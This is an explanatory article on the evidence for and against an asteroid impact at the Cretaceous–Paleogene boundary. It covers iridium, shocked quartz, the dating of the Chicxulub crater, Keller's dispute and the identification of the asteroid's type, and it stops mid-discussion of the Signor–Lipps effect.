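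## Could volcanoes have made the boundary layer?

The isotope tests on the boundary iridium ruled out a source beyond the solar system but not one inside the Earth. Officer and Drake, the Dartmouth critics who had disputed the impact theory in *Science* in 1983, thought volcanic eruptions had brought the iridium up from the mantle. In *Terminal Cretaceous Environmental Events* (1985), they argued that iridium and the elements found with it had settled over some 10,000 to 100,000 years, too long for the dust of a single impact. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth profs propose new theory on dinosaur extinction*, further samples from Italy showed the iridium rising and falling gradually.

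Chemists had also just found a volcano that gives off iridium. In 1983 William Zoller and his colleagues reported finding it on air filters at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, and chemists then detected it in fumes from hot vents on Kilauea. Zoller and two co-workers described their later sampling at the 1988 Snowbird conference (abstracts in *Global Catastrophes in Earth History*, Lunar and Planetary Institute, 1988). They drew fumes from both volcanoes through stacks of filters during and after eruptions, and measured more than 40 elements by neutron activation. Iridium was enriched 10,000 to 100,000 times in the fumes relative to Hawaiian basalt, and Kilauea was releasing about ten times as much iridium as earlier samples had suggested.

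The Berkeley team had dismissed the upper mantle as a source because its rocks contain too little iridium. The Hawaiian fumes weakened this argument by showing that volcanic gas can be far richer in iridium than the rock it leaves behind. The Deccan Traps of India were also an obvious candidate for the eruptions, since they formed over a period that spans the boundary. *Late Cretaceous and paroxysmal Cretaceous/Tertiary extinctions* (1987) extended the volcanic explanation to the rest of the layer, arguing that its iridium, microscopic spherules and deformed minerals were all compatible with a period of intense volcanism.

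### Was there enough volcanic iridium?

Carl Orth and Moses Attrep of Los Alamos tested hundreds of samples from old beds of volcanic ash. In the Snowbird abstracts they report that ash from explosive, silica-rich eruptions holds very little iridium, around 0.03 parts per billion or less. Hawaiian lava holds 0.3 to 0.4 parts per billion, of which a small fraction escapes as vapour. The worldwide layer contains about half a million tons, or 5 × 10¹¹ grams. Suppose that lava as rich as Hawaii's, with a density of 2.8 grams per cubic centimetre, gave up every atom of its iridium:

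5 × 10¹¹ g / (0.35 × 10⁻⁹ × 2.8 g/cm³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ cm³, or about 500,000 cubic kilometres of lava

If all the iridium in the erupted material escaped, the eruptions needed to produce the boundary layer would be comparable in volume to the whole Deccan province. If only a tenth escaped, they would have to be ten times larger.

Deccan basalt is also much poorer in iridium than Hawaiian lava, with less than about 0.03 parts per billion. If its iridium had already escaped as gas, as a defender of the volcanic theory could argue, some of it should have ended up in nearby sediments. N. Bhandari and colleagues, also at Snowbird, reported on sediments between two Deccan lava flows at Nagpur. Two ash layers there had slightly raised iridium, the richer with 0.26 parts per billion. The boundary layer in Meghalaya, in north-eastern India, had 12.1 parts per billion, more than forty times as much.

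The mixture of metals in Kilauea's fumes also didn't match the boundary clay. Alvarez pointed out in 1987 that the discoverers of iridium in those fumes had themselves warned that such fumes could not account for the clay's other iron-loving metals, apart from gold. A year later Zoller's group still considered the implications for the boundary unclear, because nobody had found iridium in the fumes of any volcano outside Hawaii. Orth and Attrep did leave volcanoes a minor role, as they thought eruptions set off by the impact might have supplied the layer's excess arsenic, selenium and antimony.

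The argument about duration lasted longer. Alan Huffman, James Crocket and Neville Carter studied sea-floor cores from Maud Rise, off Antarctica. Iridium there was highest half a metre from the boundary, and in one core it was also high more than two metres above and below the boundary. They concluded that no single impact or eruption could have produced this pattern. Burrowing animals had mixed the sediment over half a metre to a metre, which could explain the displaced peak but not the more distant ones. But the Berkeley team's long profile at Gubbio has only one iridium anomaly, so the distant peaks at Maud Rise are poor evidence for repeated worldwide falls of iridium.

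### Quartz that had felt a shock wave

Quartz is common in the Earth's crust and does not naturally split along planes. A shock wave of more than about 60 kilobars, or 60,000 times atmospheric pressure, breaks its crystal structure along sets of closely spaced parallel planes. Many of these planes are open cracks after a weak shock, while a stronger shock turns the quartz along them to glass. The planes follow particular directions in the crystal, and a single grain often has several sets that cross at different angles. Mineralogists had seen such planes in quartz from laboratory experiments, meteorite craters, and the sites of nuclear and other very large explosions.

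Bruce Bohor of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues found such grains in a thin claystone at the boundary in eastern Montana, in rock that had not formed under the sea. *Mineralogic evidence for an impact event at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary* (1984) reports two other signs of shock in the quartz. The grains bent light less than normal quartz does and showed asterism, a smearing of the spots in an X-ray pattern that indicates a distorted crystal. By 1987 Bohor and others had found shocked grains at boundary sites in Europe, central Asia and New Zealand, and on the North Pacific floor.

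Glen Izett, a colleague of Bohor's at the Survey, made the most detailed measurements. *The Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary interval, Raton Basin, Colorado and New Mexico* (Izett, 1988) describes a layer about five millimetres thick that contains nearly all the shocked grains. Izett dissolved the layer's clay in dilute hydrofluoric acid, then turned single grains on a spindle under a microscope to measure the angles of their planes. About 30 per cent of some 3,000 grains had crossing sets of planes. Shocked quartz grains from the boundary typically had about three sets, and some had as many as nine. Half of the 200 sets he measured lay about 23 degrees from the base of the crystal.

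About 30 per cent of the shocked grains were fragments of rock rather than single crystals. Most were quartzite, which is sandstone whose grains have fused together. A crystal that grew in magma cannot look like that. Izett also found no shocked grain containing the specks of trapped glass that are typical of volcanic crystals.

Michael Owen and Mark Anders tested the source of the shocked quartz in another way. Quartz glows when electrons strike it, and the colour depends on the kind of rock in which the quartz formed. Quartz from lava and ash glows a uniform pale blue. Owen and Anders report in their Snowbird abstract that 54 per cent of the shocked grains from one Colorado site glowed reddish brown, the colour of quartz recrystallised at fairly low temperatures. Most of the others glowed darker shades of blue, and only about 3 per cent had the volcanic colour. The grains had therefore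 come from a mixture of crustal rocks, as one would expect if something had blasted a hole in a continent.

### The grains from Toba

In 1986 Neville Carter and colleagues reported deformed minerals in the Toba Tuff, rock left by an enormous explosive eruption in Sumatra. The quartz had mosaicism, a patchy darkening under polarised light caused by slight misalignment within the crystal. Some feldspar grains had single sets of diffuse planes. These findings raised the possibility that the boundary grains were also volcanic. But Carter's group had found no quartz with several crossing sets of planes, and Izett considered this the decisive difference between the Toba grains and the boundary grains.

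The group offered two explanations for the missing sets. The first was that heat had healed them, because Toba's ash had stayed hot long after it settled. Izett replied that crossing sets survive in the hot breccia of the Ries crater in Germany and in sheets of rock melted by other impacts. The group's second explanation was that such planes cannot form in crystals surrounded by hot magma. Izett tested both explanations on pumice from Toba, from the Bishop Tuff in California, and from eruptions in Yellowstone and New Mexico. This pumice had fallen through the air and cooled quickly, so its crystals had not been baked for long inside a thick bed of ash. The crystals had no planes and no mosaicism.

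So healing did not explain the missing sets. Izett agreed with Carter that shock features do not form in crystals within a magma, but the solid rock around a magma chamber remained a possible source. He thought that unlikely, though he recommended checking it.

Shanaka de Silva and Virgil Sharpton of the Lunar and Planetary Institute searched more than 100 samples from some of the world's most energetic volcanic regions. The counts from both sides fit together surprisingly well:

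| Material | Examined by | Grains with planes | Most sets in one grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary layer, Raton Basin | Izett | about 30% | at least four |
| Boundary layer, one Colorado site | Owen and Anders | 13.7% | five |
| Boundary layers, western North America | de Silva and Sharpton | more than 25%, with several sets | not given |
| Toba and Bishop tuffs | de Silva and Sharpton | under 1% | one |
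| Air-fall pumice, including Toba | Izett | none | none |
| South Atlantic cores, five metres of sediment | Huffman, Crocket and Carter | three grains | one |

Owen and Anders viewed each grain from one angle, which hides some of the planes and may explain their lower percentage.

The critics and the defenders disagreed mainly about which features count as evidence of shock. Huffman, Crocket and Carter found mosaicism in 6 to 35 per cent of the quartz and feldspar throughout their cores, and took it as a sign of repeated shocks over about half a million years. Bohor objected that many other processes can produce mosaicism. De Silva and Sharpton pointed out that the mosaic feldspar at Toba comes from lava domes that rose after the great explosion, so the explosion would not have shocked the magma in them.

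Finding no crossing sets in 100 samples doesn't prove that volcanoes never make them. If 3 per cent of volcanic deposits contained them, 100 randomly chosen deposits would all lack them about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). De Silva and Sharpton conceded that some unsampled deposit might hold shocked quartz, but thought it would be far too rare to supply the boundary layer.

De Silva and Sharpton also made a physical argument against A. R. Rice's proposal that pressures in an explosive eruption could briefly reach 1,000 kilobars, and perhaps had done so at Mount St Helens in 1980. Rice's model treated a magma chamber like a charge of chemical explosive. They answered that gas coming out of magma drives an eruption, and that rising pressure stops more gas from coming out. The surrounding rock also breaks at less than 8 kilobars, which releases the pressure long before it reaches the 60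 kilobars needed. To reach that pressure before the rock broke, the magma would have to crystallise at several kilometres per second, which is faster than sound travels through it and orders of magnitude faster than crystals can form.

Bohor also objected that the volcanic theory needed two different kinds of eruption. Iridium comes from volcanoes like Hawaii's, which erupt fairly quietly and whose basalt contains almost no quartz. The explosive volcanoes that erupt quartz produce ash with hardly any iridium. Both kinds would have had to erupt at the same moment, and each would have needed some way to spread its products around the world.

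The impact theory also had unsolved problems. Izett found no glass along the planes in his shocked quartz, which he called inexplicable. Only about 30 per cent of his grains bent light less than normal, none of them by much. Quartz from the Ries crater is far more altered, although many scientists thought the boundary asteroid was much larger than the one that struck there. Shocked grains were also scarce outside North America. Izett counted two clear examples among 1,000 grains from Caravaca in Spain and found none in his own samples from New Zealand. Neither problem made a volcano more likely, because even a weak shock needs pressures that volcanoes don't reach, and an impact in or near North America would leave few shocked grains far away.

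### Why the quartz persuaded geologists

Luis Alvarez wrote that he saw "a sort of shock wave" pass through the Earth sciences when Bohor announced the discovery of shocked quartz. Iridium had not had that effect on most geologists. William Glen, a historian of the dispute, describes such chemical anomalies as a form of evidence alien to the people who had to judge them. Geologists needed a nuclear reactor and a chemist to check the iridium, but they could examine the quartz with a petrographic microscope, a standard instrument in geology departments.

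Geologists knew more about quartz in volcanic rock than about iridium in volcanic gas. Few people had measured the iridium before 1983, so nobody could say with confidence how probable an iridium-rich layer would be if volcanoes had made it. The Kilauea result raised that probability and so lowered the likelihood ratio in favour of an impact. Petrologists had been studying volcanic rocks under the microscope for generations, however, and Izett doubted that so many of them could have overlooked anything as striking as crossing planes in quartz. Because of that long record, the absence of such planes in volcanic rock made the likelihood ratio for the quartz large.

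Coesite had settled an argument at Meteor Crater in much the same way, because it forms at pressures that steam could not reach. Geologists who had accepted that evidence in 1960 could accept shocked quartz by the same reasoning. Forber and Griffith, a philosopher and a neurobiologist who studied how evidence for the impact built up, note that the boundary layer also contains stishovite, another high-pressure form of silica.

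According to Glen, no volcanologist had proposed the volcanic theory, and most volcanologists did not accept it. In *The unique significance and origin of the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary*, Ryder (1996) complained that the few remaining opponents of any impact credited igneous processes with effects nobody had observed. Ryder was a committed supporter of the impact theory, but the measurements support his complaint in the case of crossing planes in quartz.

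### Droplets, crystals and diamonds

An impact melts and vaporises rock, and some of the melt sprays out as droplets that harden in flight. Bohor found hollow spherules up to a millimetre across in nearly every boundary layer he examined. Some were shaped like teardrops or dumbbells, as are some microtektites, the small glass beads left by other impacts. He thought that the glass had partly crystallised in a hot cloud and that other minerals had replaced it after burial.

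Izett, who studied the same layers, disagreed. Some of the spherules consist of goyazite, a phosphate mineral, and he found tiny goyazite spheres inside gypsum that had filled larger spherules. This suggested to him that the spherules had grown in the sediment. He accepted the impact but thought that only the shocked minerals and platinum-group metals in the western North American layer came from it. Other researchers thought the spherules were the filled-in remains of marine algae. Bohor answered that the spherules also occur in rocks that formed on land, and that algae would not account for the teardrop-shaped ones.

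The spherules of sanidine, a feldspar that usually forms at high temperature, were no easier to interpret, because volcanoes also make sanidine. Alvarez admitted that his geologist friends were sharply split over them. He argued from their size that wind could not have carried them around the world, since they were as large as grains of sand. In computer models, an impact fireball could throw such grains above the atmosphere and spread them worldwide in about an hour. This argument holds only if the grains fell from the sky. Altered spherules were therefore weaker evidence than shocked quartz, although better-preserved ones later helped to locate and date the impact.

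The spinels, which are tiny metal oxide crystals, are less ambiguous. Volcanic rocks also contain spinels, but those in the boundary layer have as much nickel and iridium as one would expect from meteorite material. Researchers found them both in marine rocks and in rocks formed on land. There are two accounts of how they formed, and both require an object from space. Bohor inferred from their small size and skeletal shapes that they had condensed from a cloud of vaporised asteroid. Forber and Griffith instead describe metal-bearing material melting and then hardening quickly in oxygen-rich air, as happens to the surface of a falling meteorite.

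In the early 1990s, researchers added microscopic diamonds from the boundary layer to the evidence for an impact. A shock can turn carbon in the target rock directly into diamond. Volcanoes bring up diamonds from the mantle, but Forber and Griffith give two reasons why the boundary diamonds are different. Mantle diamonds typically contain nitrogen, while the boundary diamonds have almost none, and crystals so small would probably not survive the heat of an eruption. Some primitive meteorites also contain minute diamonds, so the asteroid may have brought some with it. Shocked quartz had already provided most of the evidence against the volcanic explanation before the diamonds were found.

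### Soot

In 1985 Wendy Wolbach, Roy Lewis and Edward Anders of the University of Chicago reported soot in the boundary clay. There was so much of it that a sizeable fraction of Earth's living matter seemed to have burned. Alvarez included this among the tests his theory had passed, but conceded that it was not a very strong one.

Any fire can produce soot, so soot is much weaker evidence than shocked quartz for distinguishing an impact from an eruption. It was also unclear what had burned. The title of one talk at the 1988 Snowbird conference was a question about whether the carbon had come from living matter or from fossil carbon, such as coal and oil. Soot from fossil carbon would not show that the world's forests had burned.

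The cause of the fires was also unsettled. In 1987 Alvarez thought the fireball's heat could not have reached far enough to start them. He favoured a slower sequence in which darkness and cold killed the tropical forests, the dead wood dried out, and lightning set it alight. The estimated size of the fires depended on how fast the clay had settled. Wolbach's group assumed the clay had settled in about a year, as the impact theory implied. If it had taken several thousand years, as geologists would estimate from normal rates of sedimentation, the same soot could have come from much smaller fires spread over that time.

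## How was the crater found, and what did it settle?

Shocked quartz showed that something had struck continental rock, but for most of the 1980s nobody knew where. The critics' main objection remained that no one had found the crater, which the Berkeley team had expected to be about 200 kilometres wide.

For a while the best candidate was a crater about 35 kilometres wide, buried near Manson, Iowa. It was in the right region, because shocked grains were most plentiful in western North America, and in 1989 argon dating gave it an age of about 66 million years. But the impact was too small to have produced the worldwide layer, so supporters of Manson also had to suppose that other bodies had struck at the same time. In 1993 new dating put the crater's age at about 74 million years, which ruled it out.

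### A buried circle in Yucatán

Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, had drilled into the crater decades earlier without recognising it. Its wells in northern Yucatán passed through about a kilometre of limestone and then hit andesite, a rock that usually comes from volcanoes, so the company's geologists concluded they had found an old volcano.

In 1978 Glen Penfield, a geophysicist working on an airborne magnetic survey for Pemex, noticed a huge arc in the data from just off the coast. An older gravity map showed a matching arc on land, and the two arcs formed a circle centred near the village of Chicxulub.

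A gravity survey measures tiny differences in the strength of gravity. Shattered rock, and the sediment that later fills a crater, are less dense than the solid rock around them, so gravity is slightly weaker over the crater. A magnetic survey measures small variations in Earth's magnetic field. Limestone is almost non-magnetic, but rock that has melted and cooled contains iron minerals that Earth's field magnetized during cooling, and instruments on an aircraft can detect them through the limestone. Neither survey can rule out every kind of buried volcano, so geologists also need rock samples, and the old oil wells had brought some up.

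Penfield and Antonio Camargo of Pemex described the structure at a meeting of exploration geophysicists in 1981. Achenbach (2016), in *The Dissenter*, writes that its discoverers did not know whether a volcano or an impact had made it, and said little about it. But Sharpton and colleagues (1992), in *New links between the Chicxulub impact structure and the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary*, credit the two men with suspecting a buried impact basin. Almost nobody followed up their report, and the search for the crater went on for nine more years. Many of the scientists looking for a crater were at a different conference, on impacts, and Penfield had no rock samples to show.

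### Waves in Texas and glass in Haiti

Sediments in the surrounding region led geologists back to Yucatán. Along the Brazos River in Texas, a bed of coarse sandstone containing torn-up lumps of mud interrupts the fine mudstone at the boundary. In 1988 Joanne Bourgeois and her colleagues argued that a tsunami 50 to 100 metres high had deposited the sandstone. The wave could not have crossed a continent, so the impact had probably been in the Gulf of Mexico or a nearby sea.

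The ejecta, the material thrown out by the impact, narrowed the search area further because its deposits are thicker and coarser closer to the crater. More than 5,000 kilometres from the crater, the boundary clay is only about three millimetres thick. At Beloc in Haiti, Alan Hildebrand, then a graduate student at the University of Arizona, examined a bed about half a metre thick, made of spherules that others had thought were volcanic. He and his supervisor, William Boynton, concluded in 1990 that the crater lay within about 1,000 kilometres of Beloc.

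Some of the Haitian spherules still had glass inside, unlike the altered ones that specialists had argued over at other sites. *Tektites in Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary rocks on Haiti* (1991) reports that the glass lay in the same thin bed as shocked minerals and a spike in platinum-group metals. It had less silicon and more iron, calcium and sodium than glass from other impacts. The paper still names both Manson and Chicxulub as possible sources.

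Carlos Byars, a newspaper reporter who had covered Penfield's work in 1981, told Hildebrand about the Yucatán circle. Hildebrand and Penfield then tracked down surviving samples from the Pemex wells. In *Chicxulub crater* (1991), they and their colleagues proposed that the buried circle, 180 kilometres across, was an impact crater, possibly the one from the K–Pg boundary. The cores contained breccia, rock made of broken fragments, with signs of shock. The andesite resembled the boundary glass in its chemistry and isotopes. It was crust melted by the impact, not volcanic lava. Another well, 50 kilometres outside the crater's edge, had gone through 90 metres of shocked breccia at the boundary.

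### Matching the crater to the boundary layer

To test whether the crater and the glass came from the same event, geologists dated both by the argon–argon method. Potassium-40 decays to argon-40 with a half-life of 1.25 billion years. Molten rock loses its argon, so the clock starts when the melt solidifies. The laboratory bombards the sample with neutrons to turn some of its potassium-39 into argon-39, which stands in for the amount of potassium. It does the same to a standard, a mineral of supposedly known age. For rocks as young as these, the age is roughly:

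age of sample ≈ age of standard × (argon-40/argon-39 in sample) / (argon-40/argon-39 in standard)

Swisher, Grajales-Nishimura and Montanari (1992), in *Coeval 40Ar/39Ar Ages of 65.0 Million Years Ago from Chicxulub Crater*, obtained 64.98 ± 0.05 million years for melt rock from the crater and 65.01 ± 0.08 million for the Haitian glass. Suppose that the crater was unrelated to the glass and could have formed at any time in the past 100 million years. The chance that its age would fall within 100,000 years of the glass's age would be:

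200,000 / 100,000,000 = 1 in 500

That is a large likelihood ratio, and researchers had identified the crater by its shape and position, not its age.

Sharpton and colleagues added a magnetic test. Their argon date for the melt rock, 65.2 ± 0.4 million years, was less precise, but the rock had cooled while Earth's magnetic field was reversed. The only reversed interval that fits that date includes the K–Pg boundary. They also found iridium in the melt rock, at up to 13.5 parts per billion, though later work showed this was far from typical of the crater.

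In 1993 Joel Blum and his colleagues compared the isotopes of oxygen, strontium and neodymium in the Haitian glass with those in melt rock from both Chicxulub and Manson. The glass was compatible with Chicxulub but not with Manson. Testing both sites was stronger than testing Chicxulub alone, because many areas of continental crust are broadly alike.

The width was also about right, though the match is loose because estimates in the 1990s ranged from 180 to more than 240 kilometres. They varied partly because a large crater has several rings and geologists disagreed over which was the rim. Goderis, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Globally distributed iridium layer preserved within the Chicxulub impact structure*, give 180 to 200 kilometres.

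By then the impact claim no longer depended on the boundary layer alone, because geologists could drill into the crater the layer had come from. The extinction claim also needed evidence that the impact happened when the species died, since a date shared by the crater and the glass shows only that one impact made both.

### Why 65 million years became 66

The published age of the boundary has since risen by about a million years. The Haitian glass shows why this did not undo the match. Three laboratories have given it three different ages, although the glass is the same:

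| Material | Dated by | Age in millions of years |
|---|---|---|
| Haitian glass | Izett, 1991 | 64.5 ± 0.1 |
| Ash just above the boundary, Montana | Izett, 1991 | 64.6 ± 0.2 |
| Haitian glass | Swisher and colleagues, 1992 | 65.01 ± 0.08 |
| Crater melt rock | Swisher and colleagues, 1992 | 64.98 ± 0.05 |
| Haitian glass | Renne and colleagues, 2013 | 66.038 ± 0.025 |
| K–Pg boundary, Montana | Renne and colleagues, 2013 | 66.043 ± 0.011 |

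The first two dates come from Izett (1991), *40Ar/39Ar age of Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary tektites from Haiti*, and the last two from a team led by Paul Renne of the Berkeley Geochronology Center. The uncertainties include measurement error but not error in the age of the standard. If the standard is one per cent older than a laboratory assumed, every age measured against it, including those of the crater, the glass and the Montana ash, rises by about one per cent, or 650,000 years for rocks of this age. Only dates measured by the same laboratory against the same standard can therefore show whether two events coincided.

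Geologists improved the standard by comparing argon dates with astronomical ones. Slow cycles in Earth's orbit leave regular bands in some sediments, which geologists can count to measure time. In *Synchronizing the Rock Clocks of Earth history*, Wijbrans, Deino and colleagues (2008) resolved a mismatch of about one per cent between the two methods, using volcanic ash from Morocco that both could date. According to *Refining the date of the K/T boundary and the dinosaur extinction* (2008), the new calibration put the boundary at 65.95 million years ago, and Renne expected any future changes to be fractions of a per cent.

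He has been right so far, but the date is not final. Zeebe (2025), in *Geochronological Calibration of Astrochronology or Astrochronological Calibration of Geochronology?*, calculates from planetary orbits that the boundary is 65.92 to 65.96 million years old, about 100,000 years younger than the argon dates. If Zeebe is right, the impact and the extinction both happened later than the argon dates indicate.

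### Keller's earlier impact

Gerta Keller, a Princeton paleontologist who specialises in foraminifera, accepts that an asteroid made the crater but argues that it struck about 300,000 years before the extinction and so could not have caused it. The dates available in 2004 could not firmly exclude this. Izett's two ages, for example, differ by 100,000 years with a combined uncertainty of more than 200,000.

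Her main evidence came from a core drilled inside the crater at Yaxcopoil in 2001 and 2002. It contains 100 metres of breccia from the impact, then 50 centimetres of finely layered limestone, then the clay that she identifies as the K–Pg boundary. The impact came long before the extinction if the limestone settled on a quiet sea floor, but the two could have happened together if waves washed the limestone into the fresh crater.

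Keller, Adatte and colleagues (2004), in *Chicxulub impact predates the K-T boundary mass extinction*, argued that the limestone formed on a quiet sea floor. In thin slices of the rock they identified foraminifera from a zone that covers the last 300,000 years of the Cretaceous. They reasoned that waves would have brought in broken rock and a mix of older species, and they saw neither. The sea there had been too shallow for planktonic foraminifera before the impact, so these must have lived in the deeper water of the new crater. The limestone also contained burrows and four thin layers with glauconite, a green mineral that forms where sediment builds up very slowly.

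The paper lists five independent lines of evidence: sediments, fossils, magnetism, carbon isotopes and iridium. Only the first two can distinguish Keller's account from the usual one. The limestone has reversed magnetism, but so would limestone laid down at the boundary, because by the paper's own figures the reversed interval began 570,000 years before the boundary and ended about 275,000 years after it. The limestone's carbon isotopes are typical of the late Cretaceous, but Cretaceous mud stirred up by waves would have the same isotopes. There is no iridium spike even at the clay that Keller takes for the boundary. Her team attributes its absence to about 250,000 years of missing sediment, so the core cannot show whether the iridium fell with the breccia or long afterwards.

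Jan Smit, who had found iridium at Caravaca, disputed Keller's fossil evidence. In *Four Arguments Why the Chicxulub Impact Has Caused the Cretaceous-Paleogene Mass-Extinctions* (Smit, 2009), he says she had mistaken crystals of the carbonate mineral dolomite for foraminifera. Specialists could have settled this by looking at the same slides. Climate Audit's *Should Keller's Thin Sections Be Independently Tested?* (2006) recounts that Smit asked Keller to send hers to an independent analyst. She called the test foolish and told him to use his own slides. The two camps at Gubbio had agreed to a blind test, and it is a pity that nobody managed one here.

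Keller also had evidence from outside the crater. At El Peñón and Loma Cerca in north-eastern Mexico, her team found four layers of impact spherules within ten metres of marl, a chalky mudstone. They took the lowest layer to be the original fallout and used its fossils and the rate at which the marl had built up to date it to about 300,000 years before the boundary. Smit replied that the layers are broken and contorted, as they would be if the impact had shaken soft mud until it slumped. Another geologist, Markus Harting, found no such disturbance at Rancho Nuevo, a nearby outcrop. In the Geological Society's online debate, Keller's side cited Harting's work as evidence that Smit had mistaken an ordinary channel for a slump.

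Sites farther from the crater are easier to interpret because the waves did less damage there. Smit points out that in the western interior of the United States and at a drill site in the Atlantic, the iridium-rich layer sits directly on the coarse ejecta. If the two had been laid down 300,000 years apart, there should be about one and a half metres of sediment between them, assuming half a centimetre per thousand years, a typical rate for open-sea limestone just after the extinction.

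The dates from 2013 are a further problem for Keller. Renne's team found that the Haitian glass and the boundary in Montana differ in age by 5,000 years, with an uncertainty of about 27,000. On Keller's account, the glass should be 300,000 years older than the boundary. Princeton University's *Haiti*, a page from her website, answers that currents had redeposited the Haitian spherules in sediments from after the extinction. That could explain how old glass ended up in younger mud, but it would not make the glass younger, because argon dating measures the time since the glass cooled.

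She also needs another source for the iridium at the boundary. She told Achenbach that it might have come from a different impact or from volcanoes, but she could not say which. In *The Nadir Crater offshore West Africa*, Nicholson, Bray and colleagues (2022) describe a buried structure that may be a second crater, at least 8.5 kilometres wide and formed at or near the time of the boundary. But in their simulations, an asteroid only about 400 metres across is enough to form it. The Chicxulub asteroid, which Goderis and colleagues put at 12 kilometres wide, would have had about 27,000 times the volume.

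### Drilling the inner ring

If Chicxulub made the worldwide iridium layer, some of that iridium should have fallen back into the crater. For 25 years nobody found a clear iridium layer there. Most melt rock and breccia from the earlier wells had no more iridium than ordinary crust. Sharpton and colleagues reported high values in a few samples, but Goderis and colleagues still consider those samples hard to interpret.

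In 2016 an international expedition drilled into the crater's peak ring off the Yucatán coast. The ring is a circle of buried hills, 80 to 90 kilometres across, that formed as the crater's centre rebounded and collapsed. The core runs from 506 to 1,335 metres below the sea floor. Shocked granite lies at the bottom, beneath about 130 metres of melt rock and breccia. Above these are 75 centimetres of silt and clay, three centimetres of grey-green marl, and then white limestone from the early Paleogene. The drill site was in a hollow on top of the ring, where the sequence was more complete than at Yaxcopoil.

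Goderis and colleagues had samples analysed in four laboratories. At the base of the marl, iridium reached about 1 part per billion across about five centimetres, compared with 0.04 in ordinary continental crust. Ruthenium, platinum and palladium peaked at the same level, and the metals were in nearly the same proportions as in chondrite meteorites. The iridium concentration is lower than at Gubbio or Caravaca, as expected where waves were still depositing sediment. Hot water circulated through the crater for more than 100,000 years and concentrated some metals lower in the core, but it seems to have left the iridium roughly where it fell.

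Goderis and colleagues used models of how long fine dust stays in the air to estimate that this iridium settled within about 20 years of the impact. The 75 centimetres of silt below it must then have built up in even less time. A supporter of Keller could reply that the silt took 300,000 years and that the estimate assumes the dust came from Chicxulub. Two features of the silt point to rapid deposition without that assumption. Its layers have the grading and cross-bedding of sediment settling out of moving water, and it contains little helium-3, which arrives in cosmic dust at a fairly steady rate, so most of it must have built up quickly.

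The core also weakens two of Keller's arguments from Yaxcopoil. The wave-sorted breccia just below the silt contains Cretaceous foraminifera, so water did carry them into the crater after the impact. Animals also burrowed into the top of the silt, which shows that burrows can occur in sediment that waves have only just laid down.

### What kind of asteroid it was

Chromium isotopes had linked the boundary layer to carbonaceous chondrites in 1998. Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues (2024), in *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, tested this with a metal that Earth's crust can hardly contaminate. Carbonaceous chondrites average 838 parts per billion of ruthenium and the crust only 0.34. If half of one per cent of a clay sample came from the asteroid, the share of its ruthenium from the asteroid would be:

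(0.005 × 838) / (0.005 × 838 + 0.995 × 0.34) ≈ 0.93

Boundary clay from Denmark, Italy and Spain had the same mix of ruthenium isotopes. The mix differed from Earth's by about one part in 10,000 and matched the average for carbonaceous chondrites, which formed beyond the orbit of Jupiter. Samples from five other impacts, between 36 and 470 million years old, had isotope mixes more like those of the stony asteroids that formed nearer the Sun.

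The result is also evidence against two rival sources. Ruthenium from the Deccan Traps would have had Earth's isotope mix. A comet's ruthenium should resemble that of CI chondrites, which clearly differs from the boundary's, though this assumes that CI chondrites are similar to comets.

Carbonaceous chondrites come in several groups that are hard to tell apart by simple chemistry. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (2025) gives a nickel-to-chromium ratio of 4.3 ± 1.3 for 48 boundary deposits, which fits the averages for the CO, CM and CR groups, all between 3.7 and 4.0. In July 2026 Georgy Makhatadze and his colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that nickel isotopes point to the CO group. *A new isotopic clue reveals the origin of the asteroid* (2026), from IPGP, the Paris institute that led the work, says the clays from Denmark, Spain and Italy are consistent with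 a mixture of CO chondrite and material from Earth.

The impactor's group is less certain than its broader class. A year earlier, Makhatadze, Moynier and colleagues (2025), in *Nickel isotope evidence for the origin of the K-Pg impactor*, had favoured the CV or CM groups, but noted that values from the boundary samples were scattered and overlapped with those of Earth's mantle. The ruthenium results may also be hard to reconcile with the new answer. Fischer-Gödde and colleagues list CO chondrites among the meteorites that match the other five impacts, whose ruthenium differs from the boundary's. But individual carbonaceous meteorites vary a good deal, so the results don't contradict each other.

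CO chondrites contain little water or sulphur, whereas many models of the impact had assumed a CM asteroid, which is richer in both. Philippe Claeys, one of the team, says in Williams (2026), *Researchers Narrow Down the Type of Meteorite that Killed the Dinosaurs*, that sulphur from the asteroid is now less likely to have been a main cause of the extinction, and that fine debris would have mattered most. But sulphur could also have come from the rock the asteroid struck, which was more than three kilometres thick and rich in carbonates and sulphates.

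## Did the fossils show a sudden extinction or a slow decline?

Argon dating could show when the asteroid struck, but only fossils could show when the dinosaurs died. In the early 1980s, many experts on the last dinosaurs thought the fossils contradicted the claim that the impact caused the extinction. William Clemens, J. David Archibald and Leo Hickey set out their case in 1981 in "Out with a whimper not a bang". Clemens taught at Berkeley, the Alvarezes' university. According to Brysse, he wrote of a K–T "transition" instead of a boundary to stress that he believed the extinction was gradual.

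Much of the evidence from land came from the Hell Creek Formation of Montana, which consists of old river and floodplain deposits. It is one of the few places where collectors can follow dinosaur fossils up towards the boundary. The fossils seemed to become rarer towards the top, and the highest bones lay about three metres below it. Three metres of river sediment could represent tens of thousands of years, so dinosaurs appeared to have died out before the asteroid hit. At sea, ammonites also seemed to vanish early, and some specialists saw foraminifera disappearing in several steps.

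The survivors were a separate difficulty. Archibald and Laurie Bryant catalogued Montana's vertebrates and found that many river and pond animals, including frogs, salamanders and turtles, had lived through the extinction. It was hard to see how a disaster could kill every dinosaur and spare the frogs. Norman MacLeod, a micropaleontologist at the Natural History Museum in London, wrote in a mailing-list post, *K/T, Sig-Lipps (or is it Signor-Lip?)*, that an explanation of a mass extinction explains nothing if it cannot account for the survivors.

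### Why the last fossil is not the last animal

The arguments from dinosaurs and ammonites depended on the assumption that a species died out at about the time of its last known fossil. In 1982 the paleontologists Philip Signor and Jere Lipps showed why this assumption is unsafe. Few animals become fossils and collectors find few of those, so the last known fossil of a species is almost always older than its last living member. The gap is likely to be longer for rarer species. An incomplete record can therefore make a sudden extinction look gradual. This is now called the Signor–Lipps effect.

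Suppose that four species die at the same moment, and that collectors have a fixed chance, p, of finding each one in any given metre of rock. The average number of empty metres between the last find and the true extinction is:

expected gap = (1 − p) / p

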